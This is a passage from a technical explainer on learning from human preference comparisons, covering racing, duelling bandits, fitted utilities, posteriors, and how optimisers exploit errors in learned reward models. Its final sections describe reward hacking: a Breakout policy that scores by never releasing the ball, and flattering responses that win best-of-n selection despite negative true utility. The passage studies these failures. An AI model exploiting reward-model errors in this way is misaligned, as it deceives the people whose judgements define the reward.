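| Random dose | 35.5% | 78.5% |

Over six months the preference-based search clearly did best, even though the team had tuned the settings of both evolutionary searches for expected utility. Over twelve months it led the value-based search by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues had fewer deaths than either search.

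The 2014 paper repeats the six-month experiment with 10,000 training runs and a different setting of the simulation, in which fewer than one virtual patient in five survived under any method. The preference-based methods had the better survival rates only up to about 4,000 training runs. One reason may be that the comparisons provided too little information. If 80% of patients die, then both patients die in at least 64% of pairs, and the rule ranks neither above the other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore made the simulated disease less deadly. The preference-based methods then had the best survival rates, but they did no better than random or constant doses on the numerical reward.

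They conclude that the reward does not truly express the goal. That seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about comparisons as a source of information. The preference rule puts survival above everything else, while the reward trades survival against tumour size and toxicity, so a method that follows the rule should save more patients even if it learns no faster. A reward with a much larger penalty for death might have eliminated this difference.

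The search also worked with far less certainty than the theorem describes. It used seven candidates per generation, an error probability of 0.2, and a cap on runs per policy that started at three and never rose above 100. With three runs per policy, the race cannot confirm which of two policies is better, even if one wins every comparison. At 100 runs, the standard formula gives a margin of 0.23 on either side. Most generations must therefore have relied on rankings that the race had not confirmed, yet the search still found good policies. An evolution strategy can tolerate this because a bad candidate selected in one generation will probably lose in the next.

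These experiments used no human judgements. If people had judged one pair of runs for each pair of candidates in every round, 10,000 training runs would have required up to 30,000 judgements to train a policy that chooses just one number a month.

### Noise and new candidates

Direct comparison takes many human judgments, partly because runs of the same policy vary, so a race needs many comparisons to tell two similar policies apart. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. This gap tends to shrink as the search succeeds, because an evolution strategy closing in on a good policy samples increasingly similar candidates. The last improvements therefore take the most comparisons to confirm.

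Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest accepting a higher error probability, because later generations can correct a mistake. This saves little under their bound. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.2 in the example with ten candidates lowers the number of runs per policy from 398 to 363, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. They also suggest accepting a top group that is only approximately right, which could save much more. A developer who doesn't care which of two policies wins when they split 55 to 45 doesn't have to resolve a gap of 0.05, and resolving a gap of 0.1 instead takes a quarter as many runs.

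New candidates also require new judgements, since judgements about one generation cannot be reused for the next. The evolution strategy carries over its best guess, its step size and the directions that have worked so far, but the race starts with no data. If one generation needs 17,910 judgements, fifty generations need nearly 900,000. Larger generations do not help, because they contain many more pairs. Twenty candidates need only slightly more runs each than ten, about 433, but they form 190 pairs, so the number of judgements per generation rises from 17,910 to about 82,000.

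Choosing comparisons more carefully reduces how many are needed to overcome noise, but a new policy still has no comparison results. To predict how it will rank before it is compared, a method has to assume that policies resemble each other in some known way.

### Choosing the pairs: duelling bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options it tries. In a duelling bandit problem, the learner chooses two options at a time and learns only which one won. When the options are policies, each duel is one comparison between their runs. The learner has an advantage over a fixed schedule because it can use the results so far to choose the next pair.

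How much an adaptive method saves depends on how much the gaps between policies vary. Suppose that of the 45 pairs among ten policies, one has a gap of 0.05 and the other 44 have a gap of 0.2. A developer who doesn't know which pair is the hard one, and so gives every pair enough comparisons to settle it, needs 71,550 judgements by the 2014 formula. An adaptive method can drop each easy pair after about 100 judgements and spend 1,590 on the hard one, for a total of about 5,990. If the developer only needs to identify the top five, and both policies in the hard pair are clearly among them, the method can leave that pair unsettled and save most of the 1,590. But if all the gaps are equally small and all of them matter, an adaptive method saves nothing.

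In their 2013 paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used football results to measure how much adaptive sampling reduces the number of comparisons. They took the eight teams that had played in every German Bundesliga season from 2002 to 2012. Each pair had met 20 times, and the comparisons were drawn at random from these matches. The task was to find the best three teams with an error probability of 0.1. When the cap on comparisons was high enough, the adaptive methods were about as accurate as sampling all pairs equally and used roughly a tenth of the comparisons. The totals were still in the tens of thousands or higher because some pairs were close to even.

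They tried three ranking rules, including the Copeland score and the average win rate against all other teams. Bayern Munich came first under every rule, but the places behind it depended on the rule. The average win rate has a practical advantage because a nearly even pair barely affects either team's average. Under the Copeland score, such a pair near the cut-off can delay the race for a long time, because one extra win may decide which team gets in.

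Neither rule assumes anything about how the win rates are related, but many duelling-bandit methods do. The setting that Yue and colleagues introduced in 2012 requires, among other things, that all options fit in one order, and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. A learner that has seen A beat B and B beat C can then skip comparing A with C. Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues go further by assuming the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings, and they choose pairs the way a sorting procedure does. Quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, orders ten items with about 24 comparisons on average, while comparing every pair takes 45. For a hundred items, it needs about 650 instead of 4,950. With noisy judges, each comparison has to be repeated, but the number of pairs no longer grows with the square of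 the number of candidates.

This saving disappears if the policies form a cycle. A sorting procedure that finds policy 1 better than policy 2, and policy 2 better than policy 3, never compares policies 1 and 3, so it misses that policy 3 beats policy 1. *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection* (2020) describes a compromise that uses a parametric preference model to choose which pairs to sample but is meant to remain robust when the preferences are not transitive. This is a sensible direction for a developer with human judges, because cycles among policies are possible but most pairs will probably fit a single order well enough to guide the sampling.

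All these methods start with a fixed list of options. If the search adds a policy, the learner has to compare it with the others, and with a continuous range of parameters the search could add infinitely many policies.

### Learning about policies nobody has run

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, let each answer bear on every policy at once. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ*, and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what the target would have done from the same starting point. To measure likeness they add up the differences between two trajectories step by step, in both states and actions. Write d(τ, θ*) for the average distance between a trajectory τ and the trajectories of the target policy. The expert's answers then follow

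Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ( (d(τ₂, θ*) − d(τ₁, θ*)) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σ sets how often the expert errs. With σ = 1, an expert picks a trajectory that is closer by 1 in 84% of cases.

The learner starts with a broad probability distribution over θ* and updates it after each answer. An answer that favours early braking makes every policy that brakes early more plausible, including policies that have never run. The expert sees only short snippets of runs, ten steps long in most tasks.

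Wilson and colleagues tried three ways of choosing questions. The first and simplest takes two policies at random from the initial distribution. The second draws two policies from the current distribution and asks about them only if their trajectories differ enough. The third generates a set of possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most, which takes about ten times as much computation as the second.

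In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the third method did as well with 50 questions as random choice did with more than 500. Random pairs were often nearly indistinguishable, because large regions of the parameter space produce almost the same driving. Choosing questions also helped a good deal in balancing a pole on a cart. It helped very little in Acrobot, where a two-link robot swings itself into a handstand, because 25 random questions were already enough. The results were also hard to tell apart in a bicycle-balancing task, where the experimenters had restricted the starting positions to ones from which good and bad policies looked different anyway.

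The fifty questions in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues can't be compared directly with the thousands of judgements in a race, because the race makes no assumption about why people prefer one run to another. In those experiments, the expert was a program that answered according to the same model that the learner assumed, using a target policy that the experimenters had designed by hand to be nearly optimal. The results show how much the assumptions help when they hold, but not how the method performs with a person who judges differently.

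Scoring a policy by its distance from a target policy counts any departure as a fault, so a car that gets out of the valley faster than the target would score worse. The learner must also be able to represent the target policy, and the largest policy in these tests had 100 parameters. The distance also depends on units. In the version of Mountain Car that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel describe, positions can differ by up to 1.8 and velocities by only 0.14, so without rescaling, position would affect the distance far more than velocity. Distance would be even harder to use for a language model, because two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common.

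The method is also less relational than its use of comparisons suggests. It gives every trajectory a number, its distance from the target, and the difference between two trajectories' distances determines how often the expert prefers one to the other. The negative of this distance is a utility function. The designer fixes its shape in advance, so only θ* has to be learned from the expert's answers.

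## Fitting a utility and scoring policies nobody has compared

Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, and this fixes the form of the utility. A developer can assume less by listing features of behaviour that might matter and using comparisons to estimate how much each one counts. The developer can then score a new policy by running it and measuring its features.

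### What two answers settle

Suppose that runs of a delivery robot differ only in g, the share of the task that the robot completes, and e, the energy it uses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The owner's utility is

U = g − k × e,

where k is the amount of completion the owner would give up to save one unit of energy. The developer doesn't know k, so she shows the owner two pairs of runs, written here as (g, e).

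- The owner prefers (0.8, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2). Then 0.8 − 0.5k > 0.5 − 0.2k, so k is below 1.
- The owner prefers (0.6, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.5). Then 0.6 − 0.1k > 0.7 − 0.5k, so k is above 0.25.

The developer now trains some policies that nobody has seen. A policy's g and e are averages over its runs, and because U is a weighted sum, the policy's expected utility is U at those averages. A policy at (0.9, 0.3) beats one at (0.7, 0.2) whenever k is below 2. Every value of k consistent with the owner's answers is below 2, so the developer can rank this pair without asking the owner. A policy at (0.95, 0.9) beats one at (0.75, 0.5) only if k is below 0.5. Values on both sides of 0.5 are consistent with the owner's answers, so the developer has to ask the owner about this pair.

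The same test works for any pair in which one policy completes more but also uses more energy. The policy that uses more energy wins if k is below the ratio of extra completion to extra energy. If that ratio lies outside the range from 0.25 to 1, the owner's two answers have already settled the pair. If it lies inside, asking the owner about the pair will narrow the range, and a ratio in the middle will halve it. Ten well-chosen questions would shrink the range's width from 0.75 to less than 0.001, as long as the owner never makes a mistake. When policies are compared directly, ten comparisons give only a very rough estimate of a single win rate.

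### Preference-based policy learning

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, built a complete learning procedure on this idea. They had swarms of small robots in mind. It is hard to write a reward for one robot when the goal concerns the whole swarm, and the expert cannot demonstrate the behaviour herself, but she can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Each round goes like this:

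1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert places it in a ranking of all the policies demonstrated so far.
3. The algorithm fits a utility to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the fitted utility plus a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, and demonstrates the best one in the next round.

The features come from the robot's own log of sensor readings and motor commands. The algorithm groups similar log entries into clusters and starts a new cluster whenever an entry is too far from all the existing ones. It describes a policy by the fraction of time the robot spends in each cluster, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. Many policies share a description. A grid world with 16 squares and four moves has about 4.3 billion policies but only 6,334 distinguishable descriptions.

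Write μᵢ for the description of policy i and w for the list of weights, one per cluster. The fitted utility of the policy is w · μᵢ, the weighted sum of its time fractions. The algorithm chooses w to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair in which the expert ranks i above j.

Each constraint requires the better policy to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack ξᵢⱼ measures how far a pair falls short of this margin, and C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. The first term penalises large weights. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this fit does not model how often the expert errs.

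In the delivery robot example, the ranking of (0.75, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.9) depends on C, a setting of the algorithm, because the owner never expressed a view on this pair. If C is very large, her two answers give k = 4/7, or about 0.57, which ranks (0.75, 0.5) higher. If C is 1, they give k = 0.5, and the two policies tie. Both fits agree with everything she said, and a reader can't tell from the fitted numbers that the ranking depends on C.

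To find the next policy to demonstrate, the robot uses an evolution strategy that creates seven variants of its current best policy, keeps the best, and repeats. It scores each candidate by

F(μ) = w · μ + α × (smallest distance from μ to any demonstrated policy).

The distance between two policies is (a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c)), where a is the number of clusters that only the first policy visits, b is the number that only the second visits, and c is the number that both visit. It is −1 if they visit exactly the same clusters and at least 2 if they have none in common. The search needs this bonus because a cluster that no demonstrated policy has visited gets a weight of zero, so the fitted utility alone would never reward a policy for visiting it. The algorithm raises α after a demonstration that beats all earlier ones and lowers it after a failure.

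### How many demonstrations it took

Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a robot simulator, with a program in place of the expert. In one task, a robot with short-range infra-red sensors, controlled by a neural network with 121 weights, had to cross a maze. The program preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a version that used the program's preferences directly instead of fitting a utility. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and fitting a utility reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

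These savings depended on the features. When the team fitted the utility to the 121 network weights instead of to behaviour, the method learned very little and needed as many demonstrations as the version without a utility. A small change in a network's weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and alter the rest of its run, so two policies with similar weights may deserve very different scores. The fitted utility also did not help in the small grid world. A search that ignored the expert and only looked for new behaviour did badly in the maze, but in the grid world it found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with about 30 for the full method.

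The count of 39 covers only what the expert saw. The robot also tried 70 candidates on its own before each new demonstration, or roughly 2,600 over the whole search. These extra runs are worthwhile if they are easy to do and the expert's time is limited.

A single demonstration can also require several comparisons. An expert might place a new policy in a ranking by comparing it with the middle policy, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 39 policies this way takes up to 171 comparisons. A search that only checks whether each new policy beats the current best needs one comparison per demonstration, so 140 demonstrations would take about 140. The saving in human judgements may therefore be small or nil in the maze, but the extra comparisons are less likely to cancel the tenfold saving with two robots.

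### Choosing demonstrations that could change the decision

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the expert's task to one comparison per round, between the new demonstration and the best one so far. Fifteen rounds therefore take 15 comparisons, whereas fully ranking 16 demonstrations could take 49. *APRIL* also replaced the hand-made diversity bonus with a measure of how useful the expert's next answer would be.

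Instead of one fitted w, the new method considers the version space, the set of all weights that agree with the answers so far. For the delivery robot, this is the range of k from 0.25 to 1. The method scores a candidate run u against the best run so far, u*, by its expected utility of selection:

EUS(u) = E[max(w · u, w · u*)], averaged over the weights in the version space.

This is the utility the developer can expect if the owner compares the two runs and the developer keeps the winner. Suppose the best run so far is at (0.9, 0.3) and every k in the range is equally likely. Its expected utility is 0.713. A challenger at (0.95, 0.9) would win only if k were below 0.08, which the owner has already ruled out, so showing it gains nothing. A challenger at (1, 0.45) wins if k is below two thirds. Its own expected utility is 0.719, and the expected utility of keeping the winner of a comparison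 is 0.730. The developer should therefore show the owner the second challenger.

The undecided pair from before, (0.95, 0.9) and (0.75, 0.5), still needs a comparison if the developer wants a complete ranking. But (0.9, 0.3) beats both for every admissible k, so she can leave them unranked if she only wants the best policy.

Averaging over the whole version space takes too much computation when there are hundreds of weights. The algorithm instead fits one set of weights to each of the two possible answers and uses each fit to represent one half of the space. In tests with artificial utilities of 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut chose nearly as well as a direct estimate from 10,000 sampled weights, though it became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew.

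Akrour and colleagues then tried the method on Mountain Car and on a version of the simulated cancer treatment. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. A program again played the expert, and in the cancer task it preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a good run by the expert and looks for a reward that explains it. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after two rounds in the cancer task and about seven in Mountain Car. The preference-based method matched it after about 15 rounds in both tasks. A standard evolution strategy, which learned no utility, did not match them within the number of demonstrations they tried.

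Fifteen answers is very few, but the team did not test the new method against the 2011 one, so the experiments don't show how much choosing the demonstrations more cleverly helped. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and the team left the effect of errors to future work.

Fifteen yes-or-no answers also cannot determine a long list of weights. Akrour and colleagues say they aim for a good policy and that an accurate utility is only a means to it. Their result is therefore good evidence that a rough utility can guide a search in which the expert checks each new candidate, but weaker evidence that the same utility could rank an arbitrary set of policies without further checks.

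### What the generalisation depends on

Two answers about the delivery robot were enough to rank policies nobody had seen because almost everything else was assumed. Each of those assumptions can fail in practice.

**The features include everything the expert cares about.** Suppose the owner also cares about scratches on the floor, but no run she compared left any. The comparisons then give no information about how bad a scratch is, and a utility fitted without a scratch feature leaves scratches out, however many answers the developer collects. Features from a robot's log can also leave things out, because the expert may see more than the robot does. In the maze, all places far from the walls looked alike to the infra-red sensors. In Mountain Car, each run stopped when the car reached the top, so the goal never appeared in the description of the run. Akrour and colleagues blame this omission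 for the slower progress of inverse reinforcement learning on that task.

A policy's parameters can serve as features if there are few of them. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, standing or running. The learner fitted a smooth function from the parameters of the movement to the person's feedback, so it could score a new movement before the robot tried it. Performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. According to the survey, the approach probably wouldn't work for policies with many parameters.

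**Most methods assume that utility adds up over the steps of a run.** They write the utility of a run τ as U(τ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the utility of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. The learner can then score a new run made of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and the developer can pass r to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner still has to work out which steps affected the expert's judgment, since the expert judged only the whole run.

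Some sensible preferences do not have this form. In the cancer experiments of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the rule compared the highest toxicity a patient reached in any month, which is not a sum over months. The developer can fix this by adding the highest toxicity so far to the description of the patient's state. She can also fit the utility to features of the whole run, but then she can't use it to judge single steps. Human judges may also depart from a plain sum by, for instance, giving more weight to how a run ended. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark that can simulate such short-sighted experts.

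**The fit uses one scale for all the answers.** Suppose half the people who judge the delivery robot have k = 0.3 and the other half have k = 0.9. Both groups give the same answers to the first two questions. They disagree on (0.95, 0.9) against (0.75, 0.5), and the even split pulls a Bradley–Terry fit towards k = 0.5, a value that nobody holds. If the developer knew who gave each answer, she could fit each group separately.

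**The developer knows how utility turns into choices.** The example assumed that the owner always picks the run with the higher utility. People don't always do this, so the learner has to allow for errors. In the benchmark that Abdelkareem and colleagues review, two methods that fit neural networks to comparisons, including the one Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, worked well only if the simulated expert made no errors. Both got much worse as the expert's answers became more random.

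### From a range of weights to a posterior

Once answers can be wrong, the developer can no longer rule out a value of k because it contradicts one of them. She can only make it less probable. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(w | answers) ∝ Pr(w) × Pr(answers | w),

where Pr(w) is the prior, her belief about the weights before any answers, and the left-hand side is the posterior, her belief afterwards. To compare two policies, she draws many sets of weights from the posterior and counts how often each policy has the higher utility. If one policy wins in nearly every draw, the answers have settled the pair. If the draws split, she should ask.

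For the delivery robot, suppose that every k from 0 to 3 is equally likely beforehand, and that the owner picks the better run 73% of the time when the two differ by 0.1 in utility, as in a Bradley–Terry model with all utilities multiplied by ten. After her two answers, the probability that k lies between 0.25 and 1 is only 57%. The policy at (0.9, 0.3) still has a 98% chance of being better than the one at (0.7, 0.2), so there is little reason to ask about that pair. The policy at (0.95, 0.9) has a 30% chance of being better than the one at (0.75, 0.5), so it remains uncertain which of those two is better.

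These figures depend heavily on how reliable the owner is. If she picks the better run only 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1, the probability for the first pair is 67%, the same as before she answered anything. A developer who assumes the wrong error rate will be too sure of the ranking or will ask many needless questions.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a posterior to train policies. For n answers, each answer contributes this factor to Pr(answers | w):

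(n − 1)/n × [1 if w agrees with the answer, 0 if not] + 1/n × 1/(1 + exp(−m d)),

where d is the utility of the preferred run minus that of the other, and m sets the steepness of the curve. With 20 answers, the factor is at least 0.975 if the weights agree with the answer and at most 0.025 if they do not. The learner therefore cares far more about satisfying one more answer than about widening the gaps between runs. But a single mistaken answer does not eliminate the true weights, as it would in a version space.

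In each round, the learner produced ten new runs, picked the one with the highest expected utility, and requested a comparison between it and the best run so far. The learner needed no model of the environment, and it reused all its earlier runs to improve the policy, including those that nobody had judged. To keep new runs varied, it limited the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one.

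Each round after the first included one question, with 25 rounds for balancing a bicycle and 40 for swinging up a pendulum. In a small grid world, the learner did better than a later method by Akrour and colleagues. In Acrobot, its median score after 15 rounds was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier preference-based algorithm under the same conditions.

However, the posterior added little. Wirth and colleagues also fitted a single set of weights by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The single fit did better than the Bayesian versions in the grid world and about as well as the best of them on the bicycle. On the pendulum it improved fastest at first but did not finish among the best. They ran only this version in Acrobot. Each linear-programming fit took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling from the posterior took 80 to 150 seconds.

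This is not surprising, because a posterior is most useful for measuring uncertainty, and the learner picked the run with the highest expected utility rather than the one it was most uncertain about. The simulated expert also answered without errors, which removed the other main reason for using a posterior. The low number of questions warrants some caution too, because the team tuned several settings by hand on the same tasks, and with a human expert each tuning attempt would have required more answers.

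### Duelling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) chooses which runs the expert compares by sampling from two posteriors, one over the utility of each action in each state and one over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the algorithm draws a set of utilities and a model of the environment and computes the best policy for that pair, then repeats this with a second, independent draw. The expert compares a run of each policy, and the algorithm updates both posteriors.

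When the utilities are uncertain, the two draws tend to lead to different policies, so the expert's answer is informative. As the posterior narrows, both draws lead more often to the best policy. The algorithm therefore needs no separate novelty bonus to move from exploring to using what it has learned.

The calculation behind the utility posterior shows which pairs remain undecided. Let x be the difference between two runs in how often they visit each combination of state and action, and let y be ½ or −½ depending on which run the expert prefers. The estimated utilities are

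r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, with M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where λ is a constant of at least 1 and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm draws utilities from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹. If two new policies differ by x in their expected visits, the variance of the difference in their utilities is β² xᵀM⁻¹x. This can be calculated before anyone compares them.

Suppose λ = 1 and the expert has compared nine pairs of runs that all differ by the same x, of length 1. If β stays the same, the variance for two new policies that differ in the same way is a tenth of its starting value, while the variance for policies that differ in an unrelated way is unchanged. Steps that both runs take equally often cancel out of x, so comparing two nearly identical runs gives the algorithm almost no information.

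Novoseller and colleagues prove that the policies the algorithm chooses converge to the best one, with high probability. They also bound its regret, the total utility lost by running worse policies along the way. In the long run, the regret grows at a rate of

S √(2AT log A),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions per state and T the number of steps taken. Because this grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step tends to zero. They believe it to be the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises in a straight line with the utility gap, not along the Bradley–Terry curve.

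The guarantee is uninformative when the expert makes few comparisons. RiverSwim, one of the test problems, has six states and two actions. With runs of ten steps and utilities scaled as the proof requires, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the expert has made about 1,000 comparisons. Abdelkareem and colleagues add that the complexity of the convergence result grows exponentially with the length of a run.

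In simulation the algorithm did much better than this suggests. The team tested it on RiverSwim, on randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions, and on Mountain Car, with 100 runs of each method. With all three ways of inferring utilities from comparisons, it clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm and was competitive with a version that saw the true numerical rewards at every step. In RiverSwim, where a small reward nearby can draw the learner away from a larger one further off, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones, because the noise helped them escape the small reward.

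This evidence is about regret rather than how few questions a method can ask. Novoseller and colleagues assume that a run takes as much effort to obtain as a comparison, as it might in a clinical trial, so the expert judges every run. The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues made 70 runs for each one it showed the expert. A developer with a good simulator and few human judges is closer to the second situation. Duelling Posterior Sampling also needs a manageable list of states. For Mountain Car, the team divided position and velocity into ten intervals each, which with three actions gives 300 utilities to learn. No manageable list of states exists for the responses of a language model.

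### Ranking finished policies

A posterior can also rank a fixed set of policies that played no part in the comparisons. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) tests this on Atari games. The experimenters took four policies of increasing quality, A to D, from four stages of an agent's training. They scored these policies with rewards drawn from a posterior and checked the results against the actual game scores. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports further tests of this kind, in which the learner had 12 demonstrations and the correct preferences between them.

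For each policy, the experimenters calculated an average score and a lower bound that the true score should exceed with 95% confidence. Ranking by the lower bound is a form of pessimism because it penalizes uncertainty. In the racing game Enduro, both numbers accurately predicted the policies' relative performance. In Seaquest, the lower bounds correctly placed A and B below C and D. The scale of the true reward is unknown, so the numbers can be used to compare policies but not to measure how good each one is.

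*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* reports that the posterior was less useful for ranking the policies in some games. It also warns that a policy can score well by doing nothing for a long time if the fitted reward gives a few points for every moment that a game continues. In Breakout, where the player has to release a ball to start, the experimenters built such a policy by never releasing the ball.

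## How an optimiser exploits errors in the fitted utility

The experimenters had to build the Breakout policy that never releases the ball, but an optimiser can find such a policy on its own because it searches for whatever raises the fitted score. Overoptimisation is the point at which further optimisation raises the fitted score while true quality stalls or falls. An optimiser can reach that point by leaving the range of behaviour that people compared, or by staying inside that range and picking candidates whose scores are too high by luck. The second is usually less harmful.

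### Leaving the range of the comparisons

Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number x, such as how much detail a language model puts into its answers, and its true utility is

U(x) = 2x − x².

More detail helps until x = 1 and hurts after that. All the comparisons involve policies with x between 0 and 0.8, where more detail is always better. The fitted utility Û(x) = x correctly orders all these pairs and every new pair from the same range, so a test on held-out comparisons shows no errors.

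An optimiser that may choose any x up to 3 picks x = 3, where the true utility is 6 − 9 = −3. The best policy that anyone compared, at x = 0.8, has a true utility of 0.96. As the optimiser moves towards x = 3, the fitted score keeps rising, but the true utility peaks at 1 when x = 1, returns to 0.96 at x = 1.2 and falls to 0 at x = 2.

A single direct comparison of x = 0.8 with x = 3 would expose the mistake, since 98% of people prefer x = 0.8 if they answer as the Bradley–Terry model describes. More comparisons from the old range would not correct a straight-line fit, but they can show that it fits poorly. About 65% of judgements favour x = 0.4 over x = 0, and only 58% favour x = 0.8 over x = 0.4, whereas the straight line predicts the same percentage for both. A developer could notice this by checking the predicted percentages as well as the order, but she would need several hundred judgements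 of each pair and would still have to guess the utility beyond x = 0.8.

This kind of error can arise in far more ways in a reward model for language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the response. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters computes 4,096 such features. As with the scratches in the delivery robot example, comparisons provide little information about features that hardly varied in the data, and optimisation can push the policy towards them.

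### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a developer draws 100 responses from one policy and keeps the one with the highest fitted score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The true utility V of each response follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The error E is independent of V and has the same distribution, and the fitted score is V + E. On average, the winner scores about 3.5 but has a true utility of only about 1.8, because V and E have the same spread and so contribute equally to the winning score. Selecting by true utility would give an average of about 2.5.

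Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If both parts are normal with mean zero, the expected true utility of a response with score s is

E[V | score = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a better response on average. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true utility, the best of 100 responses scores 7.9 and has a true utility of only 0.8, but that is still a gain. Adding candidates also keeps helping. If the two standard deviations are equal, the best of 10,000 scores 5.4 and has a true utility of 2.7.

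This happens because a bell curve falls off so fast. The probability of a combination of V and E is proportional to exp(−(V² + E²)/2). A response can score 10 with V = 5 and E = 5, where the squares sum to 50, or with E = 10 alone, where they sum to 100. The even split is vastly more likely, so a high-scoring response nearly always has some real quality. In a direct comparison, the winner would prove better than a typical response from the same policy, though by less than its score suggests.

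### Errors that leave no gain, or a loss

That reassuring result needs both independence and thin tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true utility returns to the average as the required score rises. For example, suppose the error exceeds e with probability 1/e³ for e above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 responses, whereas a true utility above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Almost every response that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error, and its true utility is only average.

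A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose scores are heavy-tailed and a policy behaves exactly like the reference, except that one time in 1,000 it gives a response with a score above 1,000. Its average score rises by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead gives a response with a score above a million one time in a million, the average still rises by more than 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. If scores were standard normal, raising the average by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

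Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but one reward model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, an optimiser could raise a normally distributed score by about five standard deviations. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it doesn't rule out strings with higher scores. A developer can also remove heavy tails by capping the fitted utility. Kwa and colleagues warn against this where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for all losses beyond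 the cap.

Thin-tailed errors that favour bad behaviour can do more damage than heavy-tailed ones. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have standard normal true utility and get exactly the right score. The remaining 1% flatter the reader and have a true utility of −2, but the utility model scores them at 4.

| Candidates per prompt | Average fitted score of the winner | Average true utility of the winner |
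|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | −1.8 |

The utility model orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, but an optimiser can still exploit its errors when there are many candidates to choose from. Ten candidates usually include no flattering response, while a thousand nearly always include at least one.

An error can also limit the gain without favouring bad responses on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with true utility between −1 and 1, and zero for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, but the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. True utility therefore levels off as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours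 the top of the mediocre range.

Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues found four possible outcomes as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which of these a developer will see depends on whether the error is larger for the behaviour that the optimiser favours, not on the average size of the error.

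### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

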